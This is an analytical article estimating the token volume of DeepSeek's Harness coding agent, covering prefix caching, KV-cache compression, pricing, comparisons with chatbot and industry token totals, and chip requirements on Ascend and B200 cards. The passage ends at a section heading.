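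*DS-STAR* (2025) provides a clearer example of extra tokens improving results. Its data-analysis agent starts with a detailed description of every data file. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it used about 155,000 input tokens per DABStep task, 3.5 times as many as a standard agent, and answered 45 percent of the hard questions correctly, compared with the standard agent's 10 percent. Unlike the extra tokens in the failed bug repairs, these gave the model new information.

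At JetBrains, Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers for five weeks. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10 percent more commits. The engineers chose when to use agents, so this does not show what would happen if a company told them to use more. Commits are also an incomplete measure of work. An engineer who investigates a design with an agent for a week and then rejects it may use millions of tokens and commit nothing, even if the decision saves months of work.

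## Why most of the tokens cost little to process

An agent sends the same text many times, but DeepSeek's servers compute most of it only once. Of the 9.4 million input tokens in the 100-step session described above, only 168,500 are new text. The service handles the rest by prefix caching, which reuses stored results for the opening text (the prefix) that a request shares with an earlier one.

### How prefix caching works

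Request 50 of that session has 93,500 tokens, and the first 92,000 are identical to request 49. The service deals with it in these steps:

1. Harness sends all 93,500 tokens.
2. The service compares them, starting from the first token, with text it has already processed for the same user. The first 92,000 match.
3. It loads the stored keys and values for those 92,000 tokens into the chips' memory.
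4. The model runs prefill on the remaining 1,500 tokens, which can draw on the loaded keys and values as if the model had just computed them.
5. The model writes its reply, and the service stores the results for the new text so that request 51 can reuse them.

The model may have even less to compute. According to DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, a guide for API customers, the service saves its results at the end of the user's input and again at the end of the model's output. So if the model wrote 300 of the 1,500 new tokens in its previous reply, only 1,200 need prefill.

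Users notice the difference mostly as a shorter wait. When DeepSeek (2024) introduced disk caching, the time before the first output token fell from 13 seconds to half a second for a 128,000-token prompt that was mostly repeated text. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* reports that the wait averaged 277 milliseconds in the December 2026 data.

The match has to start at the first token because a token's keys and values depend on all the text before it. If an agent read a file yesterday and opens the unchanged file today in a new session, the model usually has to process it again because the text before it is different.

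### What breaks a match

Any change near the start of the context makes everything after it uncached. A harness that puts the current time at the top of its system prompt would lose the whole cache match on every request. Morph, a company that hosts models for other developers, advises customers to put the system prompt first, then the tool definitions, then the history, with changeable material last. With this order, if a Harness user installs a plugin that adds a tool halfway through a session, the model has to reprocess the whole history because it comes after the tool definitions.

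Compaction also breaks the match. Switching models in the middle of a session does too, because each model computes its own keys and values.

At some companies, a match can fail because the request goes to a machine that doesn't hold the stored results. Cloudflare tells customers to label each session so that its requests reach the copy of the model that does. DeepSeek has less of this problem because it keeps the results on shared disks.

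According to DeepSeek's guide, a request can also miss when it shares only its opening with an earlier one. Suppose a user sends a financial report and asks for a summary, then sends the same report in a new conversation and asks about profitability. The second request misses because it does not contain the whole of the first. The service then detects the shared opening and stores it separately, so a third question about the report gets a hit. Subagents that start from the same instructions could miss in the same way, and several starting at once might all miss because the service takes a few seconds to store a new prefix. The requirement to match the whole earlier request may be looser for V4.1 Flash, which can resume from stored text in a way that earlier models could not.

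The hit rate therefore depends on how long sessions last and how often something interrupts them. With the values used earlier (20,000 tokens at the start and 1,500 more per step), and counting all new text as uncached, the rates are:

| Session | Input tokens | Uncached | Cache hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 requests | 457,500 | 41,000 | 91.0% |
| 100 requests | 9,425,000 | 168,500 | 98.2% |
| 100 requests, with a complete miss at request 50 | 9,425,000 | 260,500 | 97.2% |
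| 200 requests | 33,850,000 | 318,500 | 99.1% |

In a long session, the uncached share is roughly 2 divided by the number of requests. The 97.2 percent that DeepSeek reported for its service on 1 December is about what long agent sessions with an occasional cache miss would produce. It matches the third row exactly by coincidence.

Short sessions can also do better than 91 percent. The 15-request session reaches 95 percent if 18,000 of its first 20,000 tokens are standing instructions that the same user sent an hour earlier. Users probably do not benefit from each other's requests, though. DeepSeek said in 2024 that it keeps each user's cache separate, so if a million people sent the same Harness system prompt, the service would compute it for each of them.

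### Where DeepSeek keeps the results

On 20 October 2026, DeepSeek published the code of DeepInfer, the software that runs its models, and a description of the service built on it, 凤凰网 reported. According to 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* (2026), the main cache takes up about 100 PiB, or 113 million gigabytes, in 3FS, a file system DeepSeek developed, and the service keeps results from agents for three days and from chatbots for seven.

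3FS combines the solid-state disks of many servers into one store that all the machines running the model can read. Alibaba Cloud, which has adapted 3FS for its own customers, says ordinary memory would cost too much at this scale. 3FS keeps copies of the data on several servers and can read from any of them. This suits a cache because the service reads results far more often than it writes them.

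Three days is long enough to cover a session that stops on Friday evening and resumes on Monday morning. It is also long by industry standards. OpenAI guarantees at least 30 minutes by default, or 12 hours for customers who pay 2.5 times the normal input price when the text is first stored. DeepSeek does not charge separately for storing text. However, its customer guide is less definite than the October figures, stating only that unused results usually disappear within a few hours to a few days.

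DeepSeek runs a second, much smaller cache. In V4.1 Flash, every layer of the network attends in full detail to the latest 128 tokens, while most layers use a compressed form of older text. The detailed results are useful only until the session moves on. According to DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the previous system kept them on disk with everything else, where they took up nearly half the space. The company now keeps them in a tenth of each machine's ordinary memory, where they last about 180 seconds and more than 98 percent of lookups succeed.

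If a user goes to lunch in the middle of a session, these detailed results will be gone by the next request. The compressed results are still on disk, but the model cannot continue from them alone. To rebuild the missing part exactly, it would have to reprocess 128 tokens for each of the 20 layers that read the input, or 2,560 tokens, nearly as many as the 2,760 uncached tokens in an average request. DeepSeek instead reprocesses only the last 128 tokens and accepts an approximation, which made a negligible difference to answer quality in its own tests.

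Companies that host DeepSeek's open models cannot simply copy this arrangement. DeepSeek has not released all the code that manages the cache, because that code depends heavily on DeepSeek's internal systems.

### How the models shrink what must be stored

Caching on this scale is practical only because each token leaves very little to store. In V4.1 Flash, the compressed results take up 890 bytes per token. According to the paper, this is 1/437 of the figure for DeepSeek's first model, so that model needed about 389,000 bytes per token. For the average context in the December data, 98,440 tokens, the first model would have needed 38 gigabytes, while V4.1 Flash needs 88 megabytes.

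DeepSeek reached this size in several steps. A standard model keeps separate keys and values for each of its attention heads, the parts of a layer that search the earlier text in parallel. DeepSeek's V2 model replaced them with one small shared set of numbers, and the company says this change made disk caching affordable in 2024. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a second step, in which the model merges the results of several neighbouring tokens into one entry. For each new token, the model then reads only the most relevant entries.

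V4.1 Flash goes further by sharing entries between layers. Of the 20 layers that read the input, the first two use only the 128-token window. The other 18 form three groups of six, and each group shares one set of entries, with one entry for every two tokens. The 20 layers of the decoder share a single set, with one entry per token. The network therefore stores 2.5 entries per token:

3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5

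Each entry has two parts. The first holds the content, 512 numbers at four bits each, which take up 288 bytes with their scale factors. The second is a 68-byte search key of 128 numbers, also at four bits each, which the model uses to check whether the entry is relevant. Together they take up 356 bytes, and 2.5 × 356 = 890, the published figure.

The compression could lose information the model needs. To limit this, DeepSeek trained the model with the four-bit format instead of converting it afterwards. It also kept the recent window at eight bits because rounding harmed it more. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026), a technical guide by developers of separate inference software, describes the same combination. After the first two layers, each token attends to its local window and at most 512 compressed entries.

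### Whether the disks can keep up

If all the Harness tokens came from 3FS, would the disks be fast enough? DeepSeek gives a peak read rate of 10 TiB a second, or about 11 trillion bytes. Harness's 92 trillion tokens a day average 1.06 billion a second. Treating every one of them as cached input gives:

11.0 trillion bytes per second ÷ 1.06 billion tokens per second ≈ 10,300 bytes per token

V4.1 Flash needs 890 bytes per token, less than a tenth of that. Loading all 92 trillion tokens a day would average about 0.86 TiB a second, so even an hour at several times that rate would fit.

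V4 Flash's compressed results were about four times as large, so the same traffic would have used about a third of the peak rate. With the first DeepSeek model, the traffic would have needed about 380 TiB a second, and the company would have had to recompute most of the text or do without long agent sessions.

There is also enough storage space. If each request adds 2,760 uncached tokens and the model writes 1,000 more, Harness produces about 3.5 trillion new tokens a day. Three days of these tokens would take up about 8 PiB of the 100 PiB, or several times more if DeepSeek's figure includes the duplicate copies that 3FS keeps.

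These estimates assume that all the traffic uses V4.1 Flash, but V4 Pro has a larger cache, and the disks also serve users outside Harness. It is also unclear whether 10 TiB a second is the most the disks can deliver or the highest load DeepSeek has recorded. At 890 bytes per token, that would be more than 12 billion tokens a second, about seven times the average rate of the 155-trillion-token cluster that DeepSeek described in October. The figure is therefore more likely to be the disks' capacity or a short burst than the normal load at busy times.

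### What customers pay

DeepSeek's prices reflect the difference between cached and uncached tokens. When V4.1 Flash came out, TechNode (2026) reported these off-peak prices, which double at peak times:

| Tokens | Price per million |
|---|---|
| Cached input | 0.02 yuan |
| Uncached input | 1 yuan |
| Output | 4 yuan |

大G看科技 used the same two input prices in December. Tencent Cloud, which resells the model, lists prices of 0.003, 0.15 and 0.60 US dollars, in the same proportions.

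At a hit rate of 97.2 percent, a million input tokens cost:

0.972 × 0.02 + 0.028 × 1 ≈ 0.047 yuan

Without caching, the million tokens would cost 1 yuan, about 21 times the price with caching. The uncached 2.8 percent of the tokens account for 59 percent of the price, so a small change in the hit rate changes the price a lot. If the hit rate fell to 95 percent, the price would rise 45 percent to 0.069 yuan, with no change in the token count.

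The average Harness user, who uses 60 million tokens a day, would pay about 2.8 yuan a day for input. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens per request, the total would be about 5.2 yuan. DeepSeek's introductory credit of 6 yuan would pay for a little over one day at that rate, and would last more than a week for someone who uses a tenth as much.

The discount for cached input has grown. In 2024, DeepSeek charged a tenth of the uncached price. The early September 2026 version of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists V4 Flash at $0.007 for cached input and $0.22 for uncached, a ratio of 1 to 31. For V4.1 Flash the ratio is 1 to 50, a discount of 98 percent. Morph, which hosts the same model, discounts cached input by about 93 percent. DeepSeek's growing discount makes sense given that its newest model needs an eighth of the disk space, but prices also depend on competition and on which customers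 DeepSeek wants to attract.

At V4 Pro's early September prices and the same hit rate, a million input tokens would cost about $0.040, compared with $0.007 on V4.1 Flash. The gap may not have lasted, because DeepSeek had announced that it would bill V4 Pro requests at V4.1 Flash rates from 14 September.

大G看科技 argues that the low price of cached input is not a subsidy, because a card can handle 35.7 times as many tokens when 97.2 percent of them are cached. But 35.7 is 1 divided by 0.028, the uncached share, which assumes that cached tokens take no time and that the card only reads input. The article also divides a card's whole revenue between cached and uncached input, leaving out what customers pay for output. Its conclusion may still be right, since the disk figures suggest that loading cached text costs little.

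### What caching does not remove

Output is only about 1 percent of the tokens, but it accounts for much of the remaining work. For an average request in the December data, again assuming 1,000 output tokens, the amounts are roughly these:

| | Tokens | Operations | Off-peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 95,680 | Almost none | 0.0019 yuan |
| Uncached input | 2,760 | 44 trillion | 0.0028 yuan |
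| Output | 1,000 | 32 trillion | 0.0040 yuan |

These counts assume two operations per active parameter for each token and leave out attention. Without the cache, the request would take about 1,600 trillion operations instead of 76 trillion, so caching removes about 95 percent of the arithmetic. Even if all the input were cached, the request would still take 32 trillion operations for output.

Output also takes more chip time than its operation count implies, because the chips spend much of decode waiting for data from memory. 钛媒体 concludes that generating text now makes up most of the service's work, because the cache has removed most of the input processing. That is plausible but depends on how much text the model generates. With 350 output tokens per request, closer to the ratios measured at GitHub Copilot and JetBrains, output would need only about 11 trillion operations, a quarter of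 what uncached input needs.

A longer context takes more work to process even when almost all of it is cached, because the model has to compare each new token with the search keys of the whole context before it can pick the 512 most relevant entries. In a context of 98,440 tokens, these keys take up about 17 megabytes, and the chips go through them at every decode step. Uncached input tokens need the same comparison, so a line of text takes somewhat more work late in a long session than at the start.

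DeepSeek has kept this computation low. According to its paper, generating an output token with a million tokens of context takes only about a quarter more computation than with 4,000. Long contexts may require much more computation in other models, so a cached token can add considerably more work on another company's service than on DeepSeek's.

Finally, the stored results must move from the disks to the chips. A typical request needs about 85 megabytes, which takes around four milliseconds at 20 gigabytes a second, the minimum speed per machine that Alibaba Cloud recommends. The transfer can be slower in practice. Alibaba Cloud found that the public version of 3FS used less than 40 percent of the available bandwidth when data moved between the disks and the chips' own memory through the server's ordinary memory. Its engineers added a direct connection that skips the extra copy. While the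 model writes its reply, the compressed results for the whole context also stay in the chips' fast memory, which limits how many long sessions one card can serve at once.

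## How the use compares with chatbots and other AI services

DeepSeek's own traffic in early 2025, when most people knew the company for its chatbot, is the best baseline for Harness. DeepSeek (2025) describes how the company ran its V3 and R1 models, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the text. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Chinese time, the two models processed 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion (56.3 percent) came from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. These totals cover the website, the app and the API together.

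### Harness and the DeepSeek of February 2025

| | Whole service, February 2025 | Harness alone, November 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 776 billion | 92 trillion | 119 |
| Uncached input | 266 billion | about 2.6 trillion | 10 |
| Output | 168 billion | 0.3 to 0.9 trillion | 2 to 5.5 |

DeepSeek has published only one of the Harness figures, the 92 trillion tokens a day. The other two are estimates based on an assumed 350 to 1,000 output tokens per request and on the assumption that the request length and 97.2 percent cache hit rate from the December data apply.

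Harness uses about 119 times as many tokens as the whole service did 20 months earlier, but probably only about ten times as much uncached input. Most of the difference is text that the model has already processed. The ratio for uncached input would be about 17 if Harness's cache hit rate were only 95 percent, and about 34 if it were 90 percent.

The arithmetic has grown even less, because V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, compared with 37 billion for every token in V3 and R1. At two operations per active parameter, Harness would need 1.6 to 2.2 times as much arithmetic as the whole service needed in February 2025. If every request went to V4 Pro instead, it would need 9 to 11 times as much. These estimates leave out attention, which takes more work in an agent's long contexts. The average context for each output token was 4,989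 tokens in February 2025, while requests in the December data averaged 98,440 input tokens.

DeepSeek did not say how many people used its 2025 service each day, so a comparison per user has to assume a number. If there were 20 million, the average user used about 38,800 tokens a day, of which 13,300 were uncached input. The average Harness user would then use about 1,500 times as many tokens and 125 times as much uncached input. With 10 million users in 2025, these ratios would be about 770 and 62, and with 40 million, about 3,100 and 250.

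Output per user has also grown a lot. On the same assumption of 20 million users, the 2025 service generated about 8,400 tokens per user per day. The model generates between 212,000 and 600,000 a day for the average Harness user. Even the lower figure is about 159,000 words, which would take more than ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. Much of this text must be tool calls, program code and reasoning that nobody reads in full.

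The 2025 baseline includes API customers as well as chatbot users. Some of those customers were probably already running agents or processing documents in bulk, which raises the average, so the gap between a chatbot user and a Harness user is likely to be wider than these ratios. R1 narrows the gap for output, because it writes out long reasoning before answering even a simple question.

### Whether an agent uses 1,000 times as much as a chatbot

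Many people use a round multiple to describe how many more tokens agents use than chatbots. In Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026), Zheng Weimin, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, estimates that planning and booking a three-day business trip could take 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as many tokens as answering a question about ways to travel from Beijing to Shanghai.

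A small calculation shows how all three numbers can be right. Suppose someone asks a chatbot five 100-token questions and gets a 400-token answer to each. The chat program resends the conversation with each question, so the five requests contain 5,500 input tokens, of which 2,100 are new. The agent sessions below again start at 20,000 tokens and add 1,500 per step.

| | Input tokens | Multiple of the chat | Uncached input | Multiple of the chat |
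|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with five questions | 5,500 | 1 | 2,100 | 1 |
| Agent, 1 request | 20,000 | 4 | 20,000 | 10 |
| Agent, 10 requests | 267,500 | 49 | 33,500 | 16 |
| Agent, 100 requests | 9,425,000 | 1,700 | 168,500 | 80 |

An agent that books a trip in ten requests would use about 50 times as many input tokens as this chat. One that spends 100 requests on a bug would use 1,700 times as many, or 80 times as many if only new text is counted. The claim of 1,000 times is therefore reasonable for total tokens in long sessions, but far too high as a measure of the extra computing. The chat in the example is also very light, and the gap is narrower for chatbots that search the web or read a user's files, because they send much longer requests.

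Bai and colleagues found that agents repairing a bug used, on average, about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a short reasoning problem with a single answer. The chats came from a collection published in 2023, when conversations were probably shorter. The ratio also depends on how tokens are counted. The five-question chat above contains 2,500 tokens if each message is counted once, but the model processes 7,500 because earlier messages are resent with each question. If the 1,200 figure compares agents' full traffic with chats in which each message counts once, counting both the same way would give a ratio of several hundred.

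Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot and the family of models behind it, offers a more recent comparison. According to 凤凰网's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026), the models processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, and more than 200 million people used the app each day. If all those tokens came from the app, its users would average at most 900,000 each a day, and the average Harness user would use at least 66 times as many. The real ratio is probably much higher, because the Doubao total also includes tokens from business customers, coding agents and video generation.

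### How 92 trillion compares with other totals

Few companies publish token totals, and they publish them at different times. These are some of the most recent:

| Service | Tokens per day | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao models | 180 trillion | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek Harness, official API | 92 trillion | November 2026 |
| OpenRouter, all models | 30 trillion | 2–8 November 2026 |
| OpenRouter, V4.1 Flash only | 8 trillion | 2–8 November 2026 |
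| Google's Gemini, API | 14 trillion | Last quarter of 2025 |
| OpenAI | 8.6 trillion | October 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2.8 trillion | First half of 2025 |

The figures for the three American companies come from *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026). Microsoft's is a daily average, calculated from a half-year total of more than 500 trillion tokens. All three figures are about a year old or more. Doubao grew more than tenfold in the year to June 2026, so Google and OpenAI may well process far more now, and Harness is not necessarily larger than either company's API. ByteDance put Doubao at more than 120 trillion tokens a day in the spring, and it grew by half within a few months.

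OpenRouter gives developers a single API for hundreds of models from different companies and publishes weekly rankings. Zhang reports that it handled 210 trillion tokens in the week of 2 to 8 November, 56 trillion of them through V4.1 Flash. At the rate DeepSeek reported, Harness uses about 644 trillion tokens a week, about three times as many as OpenRouter handled. Almost none of this use appears in the rankings, because Harness normally connects straight to DeepSeek.

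The rankings still show how quickly the model spread among developers who can easily switch. Weekly use of V4.1 Flash rose from 33.6 trillion tokens in the week of 19 October to 56 trillion in early November. By the beginning of December, 大G看科技 put the figure for DeepSeek's model at about 100 trillion. By then it had ranked first for six weeks in a row and was handling more tokens than the other nine models in the top ten combined.

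News reports also use OpenRouter to compare countries. In the week of 2 to 8 November, Chinese models accounted for 116 trillion tokens and American models for 14 trillion, which leaves 80 trillion of the 210 trillion unassigned. One explanation is that the national figures cover only the models on the leaderboard, as they do in the October report by 杨 (2026), *中国大模型周调用量连续25周超过美国；人工智能赋能钢铁行业首批标准发布*. Chinese models would have led in the November week even if all the remaining tokens had gone to American ones. In the week of 12 to 18 October, when they had 79 trillion of 164 trillion, they might not have led on the same assumption. Many companies also buy directly from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and OpenRouter's figures include none of that use.

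National totals for China disagree by a factor of almost three. The country's National Data Administration counted about 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026. Two research institutes have since published figures for June:

- More than 175 trillion a day, from the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿* (2026).
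- About 500 trillion a day, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and partners, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). An AI model wrote this item, but 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* also gives a level above 500 trillion.

The lower figure cannot cover everything ByteDance counts, since the company reported 180 trillion for Doubao alone that month. CCID may leave out some of ByteDance's internal use or its video generation. The higher figure is large enough to include Doubao and everyone else. Harness's 92 trillion would be about 18 percent of that higher figure, although Harness did not exist in June and some of its users are outside China.

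### Why the totals are hard to compare

Much of the disagreement comes from what each count includes. 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) puts the use of models on China's public cloud services at 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, or 5.3 trillion a day. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, had 49.5 percent of that, about 2.6 trillion a day. But the Doubao models must have been processing well over 10 trillion a day by the middle of 2025 if they reached 180 trillion after growing somewhat more than tenfold. Most of their use therefore probably came from ByteDance's own apps, which a count of cloud customers leaves out. The Harness figure is also narrow, since it covers only one program on one API.

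Because of caching, two services with the same token total can do very different amounts of computing. A service for long agent sessions might reuse 97 percent of its input, while a chatbot with many short conversations might reuse half, as DeepSeek's did in 2025. At those rates, the chatbot would process about 17 times as much new text for the same number of input tokens. Companies rarely publish the share of input they reuse alongside their token totals.

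The price of cached tokens also varies between services. Doubao 2.1 Pro, released in June 2026, costs 6 yuan per million uncached input tokens and 1.2 yuan per million cached ones, a ratio of 5 to 1, compared with 50 to 1 at DeepSeek. At a hit rate of 97.2 percent, 60 million input tokens would cost about 80 yuan on Doubao 2.1 Pro and 2.8 yuan on V4.1 Flash. Bai and colleagues found that cached input was their largest expense with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every stage of a task. On V4.1 Flash at the December hit rate, cached input costs less in total than uncached input. DeepSeek's customers therefore have much less reason to keep their contexts short, and the low price may explain part of the high use per person.

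Models also split text differently, so the same passage can produce different token counts, as 天翼云, China Telecom's cloud service, warns its customers. For ordinary prose, this might change a total by tens of percent. That matters when two companies have similar totals, but it hardly affects a comparison between 92 trillion and 776 billion.

Images and video complicate the comparison more. Video models also work in tokens, but each token represents a small patch of moving picture, and the computing needed to produce it has no fixed relation to that needed for a text token. Yang, a professor at the business school CEIBS, writes that a single generated video can consume tens of millions of tokens, about as many as the average Harness user uses in a day. Yang considers video the main driver of Doubao's growth up to April. Two months later, Volcano Engine credited coding and agents as well. Without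 a breakdown, nobody outside ByteDance can tell how much of the 180 trillion resembles the text that Harness sends.

### Whether tokens measure useful work

Some analysts take totals like these as evidence that people are moving from conversation to delegated work. Zheng describes the change as AI going from "chatting" to "working". Tian Feng, whom Global Times interviewed about Harness, compares the program to a "digital employee". Other data support this view. Yang cites a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which programming grew from 11 percent of use on the platform to more than half, and agents' automated workflows produced more than half of all output tokens. CAICT's *大模型推理优化关键技术与应用实践研究报告（2026年）* (2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that its business customers' use of reasoning tokens grew 320-fold over the year to December 2025, while the number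 of messages grew eightfold. The two figures may cover different products, so dividing one by the other would be risky, but the number of questions people typed clearly did not grow 320-fold.

The comparison with February 2025 supports this view even without the cached tokens. The average Harness user has the model write at least 25 times as much as a DeepSeek user did then, if there were 20 million of them, and no one could read it all. The model is doing long stretches of work on its own, though a token total can't be used to judge whether that work is worth doing.

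Critics worry about what happens when companies treat token counts as a goal. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) mentions reports that some companies rank employees by token use on internal leaderboards. Some programmers have responded by "tokenmaxxing", or giving agents tasks just to increase spending. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Yang makes the same criticism and adds an example that doesn't require cheating. AI bargaining bots on shopping sites can end up negotiating with each other, using many tokens without making a sale.

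There is no evidence that tokenmaxxing explains much of the Harness total, although the credit and the low prices make it cheap to waste tokens. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, which profits when companies buy more computing, suggested in March 2026 that engineers should have yearly token budgets worth half their salary. He said he would be alarmed if an engineer who earned $500,000 used only $5,000 worth of tokens. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, someone who used 60 million tokens every day would spend less than $300 a year, so ranking users by tokens could give a very different order from ranking them by spending.

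Even with honest use, an agent's design can change the token count without changing the result. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compares two agents that use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control a robot. The first makes tool calls one after another, and the second writes code that carries out several actions. Both put a can of alphabet soup in a basket, but the first called the model 21 times and used 1.09 million tokens, while the second needed 8 calls and 219,000 tokens. The saving was smaller on another set of tasks, where moving a container onto a plate took 151,000 tokens with tool calls and 89,000 with code. Overall, the agent that wrote code used 65 percent fewer tokens and succeeded more often. A company that switched all its robots to this method would report much lower token use while getting more done.

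Robin Li, the chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, has proposed counting "daily active agents" instead of tokens. At Baidu's developer conference in May 2026, he argued that token consumption measures only the cost of computing, according to Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026). Baidu's announcement (2026) presents the new measure as a successor to the daily active users of the mobile internet. Cheng explains in *Baidu wants daily active agents to become AI's next value metric* that it is meant to count the agents that complete useful tasks each day. The market research firm IDC already estimates the number of active agents, at 28.6 million worldwide in 2025, and forecasts 79.4 million for 2026. Zheng considers the measure more scientific than tokens and compares paying for token use to giving the highest salary to the employee who consumes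 the most.

Baidu introduced several agent products at the same conference, so it has an interest in a measure that favours them. User counts produce a very different ranking from token counts. 吕 (2026) reports in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* that ByteDance's office agent Doubao Work passed 8 million daily users within three months of its launch. That is five times as many as Harness had two weeks earlier. Tencent's WorkBuddy had 32.4 million monthly users in September, although a monthly count is always higher than a daily one. By number of users, Harness is one of the smaller products in this market, and its 92 trillion tokens a day reflect how intensively some of its users work with it.

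Counting agents is also difficult. Someone has to decide what a useful task is, and a company could raise its count by splitting one job among ten subagents. An agent that checks an empty mailbox every ten minutes would be active every day, but it is unclear whether it would complete 144 useful tasks a day or none.

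## How many chips 92 trillion tokens a day needs

If all Harness traffic went through V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek could probably serve it with 1,000 to 2,000 cards comparable to Nvidia's B200, or with 2,500 to 5,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT (a card here means one accelerator chip package). Without caching, the same traffic would take 15 to 20 times as many. DeepSeek has not said how many cards Harness uses, so these are estimates based on operating data the company released in October and December 2026.

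### The October and December data

DeepSeek released the October data with the code for DeepInfer, its inference software. It said that one cluster running V4.1 Flash served 155 trillion tokens a day and earned 38 US dollars per card per hour. 华尔街见闻 says this revenue is based on "谷电价", literally the off-peak price of electricity. DeepSeek presumably meant its own off-peak token prices, because the price of power does not determine what customers pay.

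According to the October description, DeepSeek runs prefill on ordinary machines with 8 cards each and decode on groups of 64 to 128 closely connected cards. The service adds or removes machines at each stage as traffic changes.

On 1 December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run the service on Huawei's chips, along with measurements from 16:00 to 18:00 that day. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Ascend 950 hardware already handles substantial live traffic. DeepSeek set the Ascend results beside those of a competing product that it did not name:

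| | Ascend 950DT | Comparison card |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first output token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Uncached input per card at full load | 26,030 tokens a second | about 78,000 tokens a second |
| Revenue per card-hour | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan |

On the Ascend machines, one request in ten waited 459 milliseconds or longer for its first token.

The comparison card is probably a B200 or a GB200. 21世纪经济报道's *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (2026) infers this from DeepInfer's hardware requirements, which list Huawei's Ascend 950 and Nvidia's SM100, the chip design used in the B200 and GB200.

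The revenue figures are calculations, not money received. According to Huatai Securities (2026), a Chinese brokerage, DeepSeek assumed that the prefill cards ran at 80 percent of full load and that customers paid off-peak prices. But the two hours fell in the peak period, when prices double. 大G看科技 calculates that an Ascend card would earn 235.8 yuan an hour at peak prices.

### The formula and the input

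The two stages of inference run on separate cards, so an estimate can treat them separately and add the results:

cards = (uncached input per second ÷ prefill rate + output per second ÷ decode rate) ÷ utilisation

The prefill and decode rates are how fast one card can process tokens at each stage. Utilisation is the day's average load as a share of full load. The formula leaves out cached input, which takes almost no computing.

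The formula works only if 26,030 and 78,000 are rates for uncached input. 凤凰网 states that the Ascend figure excludes cache hits, and gives a rate of 929,600 tokens a second with them included. The two numbers agree, because 2.8 percent of 929,600 is about 26,030.

The hardware's limits support the same reading. V4.1 Flash needs 16 billion operations per input token, so processing 26,030 tokens a second takes about 416 trillion operations a second. That is roughly half of the 804 trillion an Ascend 950DT can perform at eight-bit precision. Computing all 929,600 tokens afresh would take about 14,900 trillion operations a second, far more than the card can do at any precision.

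Output is such a small share of Harness's tokens that the whole total can stand in for input. With no caching, and at the hit rate in the December data, prefill at full load would then take:

| | Uncached tokens per second | Ascend cards | B200-class cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 1.065 billion | 41,000 | 13,700 |
| 97.2 percent from the cache | 29.8 million | 1,150 | 380 |

### The output

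Press coverage of DeepSeek's table gives only a ratio for decode. Huatai Securities reports that an Ascend card in live service generated 42 percent as many tokens as the comparison card. The rates themselves come from performance charts that DeepSeek published with DeepInfer. 钛媒体 read the values off the charts by eye, so they are approximate.

The charts cover both cards under the same conditions. In each test, 64 cards share the model's experts, and the context is about 130,000 tokens long. Speculative decoding guesses three tokens ahead, and the main model accepts 75 percent of the guesses. The tests differ in the number of streams per card, meaning replies that the model is writing at the same time. The last two columns show how long each user waits per token, which is the number of streams divided by the card's throughput.

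| Streams per card | Ascend, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Ascend as share of B200 | Ascend, time per token | B200, time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 3.0 ms | 2.8 ms |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% | 3.4 ms | 2.9 ms |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 4.7 ms | 3.0 ms |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 7.6 ms | 3.6 ms |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 14.0 ms | 5.4 ms |
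| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 25.9 ms | 9.3 ms |

The row for 64 streams is probably the closest to the live service. An Ascend with 64 streams delivers about 131 tokens a second to each, near the 137.9 that DeepSeek measured in live service on 1 December, while one with 32 streams delivers about 212. 钛媒体 makes this argument and adds that DeepSeek has not published the number of streams. Live requests were shorter than those in the test, averaging 98,440 input tokens.

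Harness's output volume is unknown. If output is 0.5 to 1 percent of all tokens, or about 490 to 980 tokens per request, the models generate 5.3 to 10.6 million tokens a second. That would take about 630 to 1,270 Ascend cards at 8,400 tokens a second each, or about 300 to 600 B200-class cards at 17,900 each.

With prefill included, the total is about 1,800 to 2,400 Ascend cards or 680 to 980 B200-class cards, all running at full load. Decode uses 36 to 53 percent of the Ascend total and 44 to 61 percent of the B200 total, though it accounts for at most 1 percent of the tokens.

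### Why the Ascend falls behind under load

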